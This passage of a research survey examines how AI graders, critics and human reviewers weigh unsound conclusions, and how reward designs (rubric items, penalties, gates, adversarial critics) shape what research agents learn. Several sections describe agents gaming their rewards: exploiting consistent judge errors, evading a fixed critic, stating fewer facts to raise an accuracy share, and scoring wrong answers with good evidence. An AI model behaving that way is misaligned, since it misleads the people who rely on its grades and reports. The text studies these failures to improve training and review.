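The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. One assumption is that the answer is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change it. A long chain of steps that must all be true may not meet this condition, because small errors can add up to a large error in the conclusion. The proof is also about idealised debaters, so it does not show that current models can estimate such probabilities well.

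The memory paper's argument is short enough that this does not matter, but an agent that runs hundreds of experiments can base its conclusion on hundreds of small choices about data and settings. An honest critic may reasonably doubt the result without being able to name the choice that produced it. The prover-estimator approach suggests that a grader should be able to give weight to such a doubt. Both kinds of debate also need a judge who can settle the smallest disputed question. For the memory paper, the judge would need to run the control.

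## Do graders change their scores when shown a faulty interpretation?

When a critic or a new experiment shows that a conclusion does not follow from the results, the grade changes only if the grader gives the objection enough weight. ProReviewer, for example, recorded many faulty conclusions in its log but left them out of its reviews. *BadScientist* (2025) found AI reviewers raising concerns about a paper's integrity and still recommending acceptance.

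Such a verdict is not always a mistake. The grader may have suspected the problem from the start and already chosen a lower score, or the fault may be too small to affect the main conclusion. A single review can't show which of these happened. To find out, a researcher needs the score the same grader gives when the fault is absent.

### Two ways to measure the response

The more direct measure is a score gap. A researcher takes papers with sound conclusions and gives each one an unsound twin, which has the same results but a conclusion that goes beyond them. If the grader gives the sound version of paper $i$ a score of $s_i$ and its twin a score of $u_i$, the average gap over $n$ papers is

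$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - u_i)$$

For the memory paper, the sound version would conclude only that the agent scored 3.0 points higher with the module, while the twin would conclude that the module improves planning. Both have the same code, numbers and citations, so a grader who checks only those will give them the same score. The twin can even score higher, making the gap negative, because a broader claim can make a paper seem more important. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers with a broader framing.

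To test a critic, the researcher measures the gap twice, once when the grader sees the critic's objections and once when it does not:

$$\Delta G = G_{\text{with critic}} - G_{\text{without critic}}$$

If the objections lower both versions' scores by the same amount, $\Delta G$ is zero and the critic has only made the grader stricter.

The other measure is the share of a review's criticisms that concern the paper's conclusions. It is easier to use because it needs no twins and works on existing reviews. But the share can rise while the gap stays the same, as in this table of invented scores out of 10.

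| Grader | Share of criticisms about conclusions | Sound version | Unsound twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 10% | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Told to write more about conclusions | 40% | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Told to let an unsupported main conclusion limit the score | 10% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The second grader writes more about both versions. It might ask whether the module would help on other benchmarks, which is a fair question about either one, and it takes a point off each, so the sound version's lead does not grow. The third grader writes no more about conclusions than the first, but one of its objections decides the score, so a developer who looked only at the share would pick the wrong grader.

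Extra criticism can fail to widen the gap for other reasons. The rubric may give conclusions too little weight, as the ten-item rubric did for the memory paper. A grader might also form an overall opinion first and then write criticisms to fill out the review. The share also rises if the grader stops commenting on code.

Scores vary from run to run, so a gap between the scores of a paper and its unsound twin means little unless it is larger than the change after a neutral edit, which is the comparison Dycke and Gurevych made. The gap can also appear for the wrong reason, for example because the edited conclusion reads awkwardly, so the researcher has to check that the review of the unsound twin mentions the actual fault.

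### When sub-scores repeat the overall impression

A developer might ask the grader for a separate interpretation score to give conclusions more weight, but this helps only if the grader judges interpretation separately. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026), a study of student work, suggests that it may not. The study analysed AI grades for 3,041 student answers to 50 open-ended computer science questions. Three inexpensive models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Google's Gemini family, had scored each answer on coverage and accuracy, on justification and reasoning, and on terminology and clarity.

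The correlations between these sub-scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect proportion. The researchers also calculated the variance inflation factor, which measures how far one score repeats the others:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one sub-score that the others can predict. The highest factor was 44.6, for Qwen's coverage score. This corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.98, so the coverage score gave a teacher almost no information beyond Qwen's other two sub-scores.

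This overlap makes the weights hard to adjust. When Zhao and colleagues used DeepSeek's sub-scores to predict the teachers' grades, the best-fitting formula gave terminology a negative weight, even though answers with higher terminology scores tended to get higher grades. That weight reflected only the small part of the terminology score that the other two sub-scores didn't account for.

Some of the overlap is probably real, because a student who covers a topic well will often explain it well too. The teachers gave only one overall grade, so there are no human sub-scores to show how much overlap to expect. The answers were also short, at about 540 characters on average, which gave the models little material for separate judgements. But the researchers cite a 2025 study by W. Li and colleagues, which found more generally that AI judges applying several criteria at once tended to give similar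 scores on all of them.

The models were also less likely than teachers to point out a misconception in their written comments. Teachers did so in 15.0% of comments, compared with 4.8% to 7.4% for the models. For the weakest answers, teachers did so in 31.5% of comments and the models in 5% to 7%. The models mostly listed what an answer had left out and suggested improvements. A misconception is probably the closest thing in a student's answer to a faulty interpretation in a paper. These percentages come from searching the comments for typical words, such as "incorrect". The teachers' comments were more than twice as long, so length may explain part of the difference.

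If graders of research behave this way, a tidy version of the memory paper might get 9 out of 10 each for method, writing and interpretation. The interpretation score would then just repeat the grader's general impression, and giving it more weight would achieve nothing. AI reviewers may do better on research papers, since rhetoric did not change all their sub-scores equally in the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues.

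A developer can test this by changing only a paper's conclusion and checking whether the interpretation score falls more than the other scores. Asking for the interpretation score in a separate request, before the grader has given any others, might also help keep it independent.

### Three conferences

Student answers are very different from research papers, but three large AI conferences have studied AI assistance in their own peer review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 that gave human reviewers automatic feedback on their reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26 that added an AI review to every paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 on allowing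 reviewers to use language models. None of the three compared sound papers with unsound versions of the same papers, and they measured different things.

| Conference | Text of the reviews | Scores | Attention to conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, against 9.4% of the control group | No significant difference in the average change | Not measured |
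| AAAI-26 | Participants' opinions of review quality | No comparison of scores, but 13.8% of committee responses said the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation | Only through opinions, such as whether a review overemphasised minor issues |
| ICML 2026 | Reviews were about 5.5% to 7% longer when the rules allowed some AI help | Almost identical (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6) | Not measured |

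### ICLR 2025: feedback on reviews

About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the ICLR system checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, then privately suggested improvements. If a reviewer of the memory paper had asked for "stronger baselines", the system might have suggested specifying which baselines and why. In one real case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

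The revision rate of 26.6% makes the system look slightly more effective than it was, because it excludes about one in six of the reviews selected for feedback. In most of those, the system had found nothing to improve. If none of them changed, reviewers revised 22.4% of all the selected reviews, which is still 13 percentage points more than in the control group. The revisions also seem to have improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, although in every case the reviewer had followed most of the feedback.

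The feedback had little effect on scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, which is also not a significant difference. Reviewers who revised their text were more likely to lower their soundness score than those who ignored the feedback, but they chose to revise, so they may have been more careful reviewers to begin with.

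Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to clarify points a reviewer had already made, and it had no access to the scores. Its feedback couldn't have mentioned a missing control to the reviewer of the memory paper unless the reviewer had already raised something similar. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a system can make reviewers weigh conclusions, but it does show that reviewers can make their criticism more specific without changing their average score.

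The average score could stay the same even if clearer criticism widened the gap in scores between sound and unsound papers, because higher scores for sound papers could offset lower scores for unsound ones. To detect this, researchers would need to know which papers were unsound.

### AAAI-26: an extra AI review

At AAAI-26, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check mathematics and search the web for related work. The organisers told it not to give a score or recommend a decision, so it could affect the outcome only by influencing the people who read its review.

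Among committee members' responses to an optional survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that would have been hard for a human reviewer to catch. Only 13.8% agreed that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. If the same people answered both questions, then in at least about a third of cases, the AI review found something hard to catch without changing the reader's mind.

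It looks as if committee members noticed the concerns but didn't weigh them in their evaluations. But some of the concerns may have been correct and still too minor to justify changing an evaluation. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones at identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues. In written comments, some said the system had difficulty judging which problems mattered most.

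The survey also can't show how the AI reviews affected scores, because every paper received one, so there was no control group, and people don't always know what influenced them. About 1,400 of the responses came from committee members rating AI reviews, out of a committee of more than 28,000, and those who replied may have had stronger opinions than the rest. The 13.8% is only a rough sign that an extra critique usually doesn't change a reviewer's opinion.

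### ICML 2026: allowing reviewers to use AI

The ICML experiment had a control group and measured scores, but it tested a different kind of help. One group of reviewers could not use language models. The other could use them to understand a paper and its related work and to polish a review, but not to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive rules, then compared their scores on the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The average difference was 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. In a second comparison, they randomly moved 1,686 papers to the ban and left 15,191 as they were. The acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive rules.

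In this experiment, the standard deviation of scores was 0.72 under the permissive rules and 0.74 under the ban, and the two distributions did not differ significantly. If AI help had lowered the scores of unsound papers and raised those of sound ones, the scores should have been more spread out under the permissive rules. A large change in the gap between sound and unsound papers is therefore less likely, but a change limited to a few badly flawed papers would hardly show up in these figures.

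The two groups also behaved more alike than the rules intended. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rules reported at least one prohibited use. In a sample of reviews, a program that detects AI-written text classified 48.2% of those written under the ban as human-written, and 35.4% of those written under the permissive rules. The program makes mistakes, but if these figures are roughly right, the rules changed how only about one review in eight was written. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of a policy, which is probably much weaker than the effect of showing every reviewer a critique.

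The longer reviews are a reason to be cautious about judging a review by its text. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive rules in the comparison of papers, but not in the comparison of reviewers. About half of that small difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. They also cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which evaluators preferred reviews padded with text that added no useful information. A longer passage about conclusions could raise a review's rating in the same way, even if nothing in the passage should affect the score.

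Human reviewers may also fail to notice the fault. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Reviewers who miss a fault can't adjust their scores for it, so an unchanged score doesn't show how they would have weighed the fault if they had noticed it.

### Clinicians and spin

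Medical researchers have come closer to measuring the score gap. They call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. For example, an abstract might ignore the main outcome and emphasise a favourable result in a small group of patients.

*Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, a study of reports for an American funder of medical research, divides spin into four kinds: biased reporting, inappropriate interpretation, unjustified claims about causes, and extrapolation beyond the people, treatments or outcomes studied. The memory paper's faults resemble the last two, since it claims a cause without the necessary control and draws a conclusion about planning from an overall score. One reviewer in the study wrote, "Given the lack of a comparison group, evaluating effectiveness may not be possible," a comment that would almost fit the memory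 paper.

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin affects experts. They chose published cancer trials in which the main result was not statistically significant but the abstract's conclusion contained spin, and wrote a second version of each abstract without it. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. The clinicians rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

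Both versions described the same trial, so ideally the ratings would have been the same. Clinicians who read a version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points higher (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35) and the trial's rigour 0.59 points lower (p = 0.034) than clinicians who read a version without it.

This may be another case of readers noticing a problem without taking it into account when judging the conclusion. A reader who thinks a trial is less rigorous should, if anything, have less confidence in the benefit it claims. But the published figures are averages across clinicians, so they can't distinguish this from another possibility, that some clinicians recognised the spin and marked down the trial's rigour while others missed it and believed the claim.

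### Models that recognise spin and still respond to it

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to 22 language models, using 30 pairs of abstracts from the clinicians' study. In separate prompts, they asked each model whether an abstract contained spin and how beneficial the treatment would be. They could then compare whether a model noticed spin with whether it took the spin into account when judging the treatment.

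The models recognised spin with an average accuracy of 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But the models rated the treatments an average of 3.38 points higher in the versions with spin, nearly five times the clinicians' difference. Every model, including those good at recognising spin, had a larger difference than the clinicians.

One of the trials tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. Among all the women, doctors found precancerous changes in 21.8% with the addition and 19.9% without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.143). The abstract with spin emphasised women whose earlier test had shown only mild abnormalities. In that group the rates were 14.4% and 11.4%, and the abstract's conclusion was that the addition provided a "clinically meaningful increase" in detection. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7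 out of 10 for this version and 3 for the version without spin.

The versions differed in content as well as wording. To remove spin, Boutron and colleagues sometimes had to restore an unfavourable result or take out a distracting one. A reader of the original abstract therefore had less information, and part of the gap may be a reasonable response to the abstract's content. This applies to the clinicians as well as the models, so it probably doesn't explain why the models' gap was so much larger. How much larger is still uncertain, because a model that uses more of the ten-point scale will also show a larger gap. The models are also old, and newer ones may have a smaller gap.

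Yun and colleagues also asked the models to rewrite the abstracts in plain language for a reader of about ten. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and their ratings were still 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. A critic or grader that reads extracted claims instead of the whole paper could be misled in the same way. Simpler wording may remove the confident style, but the summary can still repeat a misleading choice of results.

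### Asking about spin before asking for a rating

The researchers then tried three ways of making the models take spin into account. In two, they told the model whether the abstract contained spin, using either the model's own earlier answer or the correct one. In the third, they used a single prompt to ask the model to decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment in light of its answer. The table gives the average difference in rated benefit between the versions with and without spin.

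| What the model received | Cancer abstracts | Other medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question about benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Its own earlier answer about spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The correct answer about spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| A prompt to look for spin first, then rate | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than with the correct answer |

For the cancer abstracts, having the models look for spin first removed about two thirds of the difference and brought them close to the clinicians' 0.71. This worked better than telling them the correct answer, perhaps because a model that has just looked for spin is more likely to use what it found than one given only a label. The models' own earlier answers helped much less, so the order and connection of the two questions seem to matter as well as the ability to recognise spin.

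The results were less encouraging for the other 150 abstracts, which came from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research and had spin-free versions written by GPT-4o. The models recognised spin in this set only 60% of the time, and giving them their own answers did not help. Giving them the correct answer still cut the difference by almost half. A prompt can probably make a grader use a fault it has noticed, but it helps much less when the grader has missed the fault.

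The difference may have shrunk because a question about spin made the models rate every treatment lower, not because they interpreted the trials better. In the colposcopy example, GPT-4o Mini's rating for the abstract with spin fell from 7 to 4 when it checked for spin first, but its rating for the neutral version also fell, from 3 to 2. The rating for the abstract with spin fell more, as it should have, but this is only one example. A stronger test would be to tell the model that a neutral abstract contains spin and see whether it lowers its rating of the treatment.

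The strict prompt that Li, Wang and colleagues gave to AI reviewers was less effective than the spin prompt, perhaps because it set a general standard of evidence for the whole review, while the spin prompt asked about one specific fault and required an answer before the rating. The comparison is only suggestive because the papers, models and scores were all different. For the memory paper, a prompt like the spin prompt would ask the grader whether the main conclusion goes beyond the results, then ask for a score in light of the answer. The grader should then lower the score of the version that claims better planning and keep the same score for the version that reports only the 3.0-point rise.

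### Changing the conclusion instead of the score

Journals can also try to get authors to remove spin. Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this on the conclusions of abstracts in *A randomized trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin* and found no significant effect. The trial assessed the authors' text, so it does not show whether editors or reviewers changed their opinion of a manuscript.

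The study of reports for the American funder reached a more hopeful conclusion, stated in its title. Its examples of reviewers' comments are mostly specific. In one, the reviewer asks whether a small change in a patient's score is clinically meaningful, and in another, the reviewer asks the authors to warn in the abstract that confounding might explain a result. An author can tell from comments like these which claim to narrow, and a later grader can check whether the author did so. If the score depends on that check, the author can't recover the lost marks just by adding a general paragraph of limitations.

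## What happens when an agent is trained against these checks?

When a grade is used as a reward, a check on conclusions also affects what the agent learns to write. The effect depends on where the check enters the reward and how often the check is wrong. Agents trained with rubrics, citation checks and critics have become better at finding facts and citing them. It is less clear whether they draw better conclusions, because most of the experiments did not measure this.

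### An item, a penalty or a gate

A developer can make a check on the main conclusion one rubric item among many. Alternatively, the grader can subtract a fixed penalty $L$ when the conclusion fails the check. The strictest option is a gate, under which the agent gets no reward if the conclusion fails.

The table shows scores for the memory paper and for the rival paper that includes the comparison missing from the memory paper but has one incorrect citation. The scores are calculated for a grader who makes no mistakes. For the penalty and the gate, the starting score is the share of the nine checkable items that the paper passes.

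| Reward design | Memory paper | Rival paper |
|---|---|---|
| One item in ten | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Penalty of 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.89 |

The penalty and the gate both rank the sounder paper higher, but a gate can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Methods like Zhu and colleagues' compare several reports on the same question, and if every report fails the gate, they all get zero. Under a penalty, the same reports would still score differently on their checkable parts, so the agent would learn to improve those parts in reports whose conclusions are unsound.

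### How false alarms weaken the signal

Real critics make mistakes. Suppose a critic flags an unsound conclusion with probability $t$ and a sound one with probability $f$, and two reports have the same score $S$ apart from the penalty. On average, the sound report receives $S - Lf$ and the unsound one $S - Lt$, so the advantage of a sound conclusion is

$$(S - Lf) - (S - Lt) = L(t - f)$$

The formula also covers the other two designs. A rubric item worth 0.1 works like a penalty of 0.1, and a gate works like a penalty equal to the whole score $S$.

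The table uses invented numbers, with $L = 0.4$ and a critic that catches 60% of unsound conclusions ($t = 0.6$). The last column gives the number of pairs, each with one sound and one unsound report, needed for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

| False-alarm rate $f$ | Average advantage of a sound conclusion | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | About 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | About 200 |
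| 0.6 | 0 | No number is enough |

The critic detects just as many faults in every row, but in the last row its false alarms have erased the signal. A larger penalty would not help, because $L$ cancels out of the number of pairs:

$$n = \frac{4\,[t(1-t) + f(1-f)]}{(t-f)^2}$$

Raising $L$ makes the critic's verdict count for more against the rest of the score, but it doesn't make the verdict more informative.

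False alarms also add up when a report has several conclusions. If the critic checks five sound conclusions with $f = 0.1$ and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of them in 41% of reports. If one of the five is unsound, it will flag at least one in 74% of reports. The difference in flag rates between sound and unsound reports therefore shrinks from 0.50 with a single conclusion to 0.33 with five, which is a good reason to apply a penalty or gate only to the main conclusion.

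Chen, Yu and Wang's agent flagged 88.5% of problem claims and 32.8% of supported ones, which would still leave an advantage of about $0.56L$ per claim. But real false alarms may follow a pattern. If a critic objected to nearly every causal claim, an agent trained against it might learn to stop making causal claims, even those its experiments support.

### How reliable rubric judges are

A judge model that scores rubric items also has values of $t$ and $f$. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of an AI output and a rubric item, 1,615 of them from research reports. People had decided whether each output satisfied its item.

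The researchers measured balanced accuracy, $B$, which is the average of the share of satisfied items that the judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied items that it rejects. In the notation above, $B = (t + 1 - f)/2$, so $t - f = 2B - 1$. The table applies this to the "logic" items in research reports, which concern reasoning and conditions.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, all report items | Balanced accuracy, logic items | $t - f$, logic items |
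|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 91.2% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 86.4% | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 82.1% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 53.4% | 0.07 |

The best judge did about as well as the human annotators, who averaged 94.5% against the final labels. The smallest model would provide almost no signal. Judges were less accurate on logs of coding agents, where the best score was 89.4%. These logs averaged 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the research reports.

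These figures probably overstate how well judges would grade interpretation, because Peng and colleagues removed items that required subjective judgement, depended on missing information or combined several conditions. An item such as "The conclusion follows from the results" could be removed for any of these reasons.

Most of the judges' mistakes were either accepting an item when the output satisfied only part of it or adding requirements that the item did not contain. The first mistake would let an agent pass "considers alternative explanations" with a single sentence. A stricter prompt did not reliably fix these mistakes. When tested on a fifth of the data, it lowered accuracy on research reports for four of the six models.

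A judge's random mistakes average out over many reports, but an agent can learn to exploit a consistent one. Asking the same judge three to five times removed most of the random variation, and asking more times helped little. Using different models may help more, since the leading three shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on research reports.

### A gate on the right answer

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) used a real gate to train search agents, which find short factual answers through a long series of web searches. A question might ask where a novelist studied but identify her only through the translator of one of her books. A language model splits each question into single facts, and each fact becomes a rubric item. An item passes the gate only if the agent names the people or things involved, the pages it cites support the fact, and the fact connects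 to the final answer through other supported facts.

The reward for a response is

$$R = 0.7\,A + 0.3\,A\,E$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is the share of rubric items satisfied, relative to the best response in the group. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are. A right answer earns 0.7 without evidence and up to 1 with it.

The table gives accuracy for the smaller of two models on four sets of difficult search questions.

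| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Gated evidence reward | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| Evidence reward without the gate | 13.3% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 40.8% |
| Gate, but no check that facts connect | 15.1% | 20.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% |

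Without the gate, the agent performed worse on all four sets than it had before reinforcement learning. Few responses in a group are right early in training, so a wrong answer with good evidence can score above the group's average, and the agent learns to imitate it. Without the connection check, agents learned to find facts that satisfied individual items but were unrelated to the answer.

This is the clearest evidence here that a gate can work better than adding up merits. But the gate relied on a known answer, and the researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may not transfer directly to open-ended questions. Also, the connection check tests whether facts concern the same people or things, not whether they support an explanation. The memory paper's two scores and its planning claim would count as connected because they all concern the same module.

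Zhang and colleagues also had the trained agents write research reports, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded. The larger model's insight score was 28.9 before reinforcement learning, 31.7 after training with a reward for correct answers alone, and 35.9 with the gated evidence reward. Insight improved more than comprehensiveness, readability or instruction following, which suggests that the benefit went beyond citations. However, a single judge model gave all the scores, and nobody tested whether the new conclusions were sound or only more ambitious.

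### Rubrics that change during training

*DR Tulu* trained its agent on open-ended questions, which have no right answer to use as a gate. A language model first searches the web and writes a set of rubric items for each question. During training, it compares several of the agent's reports and adds items for strengths and faults that the rubric doesn't yet cover. The procedure drops any added item on which every report gets the same score and keeps the items whose scores vary most. Without the added items, average performance was up to two points lower.

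This selection may remove checks on the hardest questions of interpretation. If every version of the memory paper lacked the matched control, they would all score zero on an added item that checked for it, and the procedure would drop that item. Items about headings or citations would stay if the reports differed on them. The initial items are never dropped, so one of them could still cover the control. Nobody has measured how often the procedure drops an important item for this reason.

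The usual design of rubrics may also favour surface features. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric partly by its division into independent criteria that a grader can verify separately. Whether a conclusion follows depends on several parts of a paper at once, so a model asked to write such criteria might write them about a number or a citation instead. This is an inference from the definition, not an experimental result.

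The *DR Tulu* scores show which abilities improved first. ScholarQA-CS2 is about scientific literature, and its score includes citation quality.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After 1,000 steps | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 40.1 | 45.4 |

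After 1,000 steps, the ScholarQA-CS2 score had made 84% of its eventual gain, while the other three scores had made between 17% and 28%. In a separate 500-step run that used the same general rubric for every question, ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 73.4 to 80.6 and the other three scores fell.

Good citation seems to be one of the first things the agent learned. Another possible explanation is that ScholarQA-CS2 was the most familiar benchmark, since many of the training questions also came from a collection about scientific literature. The separate reward for citations was probably not essential, because continuing the same run with and without it gave similar results.

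The finished model, DR Tulu, improved on all four benchmarks, so training did more than fix its citations. But on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants, systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts that experts expected in the answer. DR Tulu remained competitive on whether its citations supported its claims and on a measure of synthesis, though the synthesis measure only checks that a report contains a statement relating several sources, not whether the statement is correct.

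Singha Roy and colleagues found that most of DR Tulu's main claims materially overstated the evidence, a result that bears more directly on its conclusions. They did not test the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so training could have raised or lowered that rate, but it clearly did not eliminate overstatement.

### A critic trained against the author

A fixed rubric can miss an agent's worst mistake, and checking for every possible mistake takes a lot of work. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to choose what to check. The method has three parts.

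1. A generator writes several outputs for the same task.
2. The critic reads each output and proposes a criterion that it probably fails. For a biography, this is a fact that is likely to be wrong. For a program, it is a test case that is likely to break it.
3. An external validator checks the criterion. If the output fails, the critic wins. If the output passes or the criterion is invalid, the critic loses.

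Training makes outputs that pass more likely than outputs that fail, and successful criticisms more likely than unsuccessful ones. The generator therefore learns to avoid mistakes the critic can find, while the critic learns to find the mistakes that remain. In symbols, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi^g} \min_{\pi^c} \mathbb{E}[R(s, a, c)]$$

where the generator $\pi^g$ writes output $a$ for task $s$, the critic $\pi^c$ proposes criterion $c$, and $R$ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reasoning is that an output meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. This resembles Dycke and Gurevych's rule, under which one broken link makes a finding unsound.

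For biographies, the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. The generator trained on 120 people and wrote about 50 others. With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 76,800 checks during training. Checking every fact during training took 438,949 checks and gave 86.7%.

The gains in programming were smaller. The average score across several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training on every available test gave 52.3 and 55.9, respectively. RLAC used about 2,000 problems instead of 22,000, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

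Wu and colleagues then changed parts of the system, using a smaller model that also wrote eight-sentence biographies.

| Version | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Critic that does not learn | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Full system | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

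When verdicts are random, $t = f$ and the formula predicts no useful signal. The generator trained on them did slightly worse than before training. Training against the critic that did not learn gave the highest share of correct facts, but partly because the generator stated fewer facts. A developer who looked only at this percentage would prefer that generator, although its biographies contain less correct information than the untrained model's.

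In the programming experiment, the fixed critic also became easier to evade. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. An agent could probably learn to evade a fixed critic of conclusions as well.

RLAC works because its validator keeps the generator from being penalized for false alarms. Checking Wikipedia can settle a date of birth, and running a program can expose a bug, but interpretation usually has no such validator. For the memory paper, the critic could propose that the plain agent would also reach 64.0 with equal computation, and a control run could check this, but no single run can establish whether the benchmark measures planning.

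### A critic rewarded for useful advice

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic without an external validator. The critic comments on a draft, and another model, the actor, revises it. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, receives both drafts and the comments, and scores the exchange from 1 to 10 on whether the critic identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the draft improved.

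The critic writes four critiques of each draft and learns from their relative scores. The actor then learns to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. Repeating both steps for three rounds lets the critic adapt to the actor's new weaknesses. The table gives results for research reports. The first two measures compare a report with a list of reference points.

| Critic used to train the actor | Points covered | Points contradicted | Report quality |
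|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 1.15% | 81.9 |
| Larger model, not trained as a critic | 73.5% | 1.11% | 82.5 |
| Critic trained once | 75.2% | 1.09% | 82.6 |
| Critic and actor trained in turn | 76.1% | 1.03% | 83.2 |

The improvements are consistent but modest, and coverage improved the most. A report can cover more points without drawing a better conclusion from them. The reports also contradicted very few points to begin with, which left little room to reduce contradictions.

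A second draft might be better just because the actor tried again. A separate test, on general writing tasks, controlled for this, which the memory paper did not. Revising without any criticism raised the score by 0.97 points, and criticism meant for a different draft raised it by 0.55. Criticism of the actual draft raised it by 2.78, so the content of the criticism mattered.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 score some of the exchanges, and it chose the same best criticism as the original judge for 89.5% of prompts. This makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one judge, but two models can share a mistake. Three people compared pairs of outputs and mostly preferred those from the critic and actor trained in turn, but the comparison covered only 50 general writing prompts.

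This reward could also favour advice that is easy to follow. An actor that can only rewrite text cannot run the memory paper's missing control, so the critic would get little reward for suggesting it. The critic might get more for suggesting that the paper say the module "may improve planning". This is conjecture, but a developer could reduce the risk by letting the actor run experiments.

### Keeping a correct answer under criticism

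Training against a critic could also teach an agent to withdraw sound claims along with unsound ones. Suppose the memory paper included the matched control and a critic still objected that computation might explain the gain. The agent should keep its conclusion on that point, but if objections reduce its reward, it may learn to withdraw the conclusion anyway.

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for this problem. A model answers a scientific question, receives a template comment that challenges, questions or supports its answer without revealing the right one, and then answers again. The reward depends on both answers.

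| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
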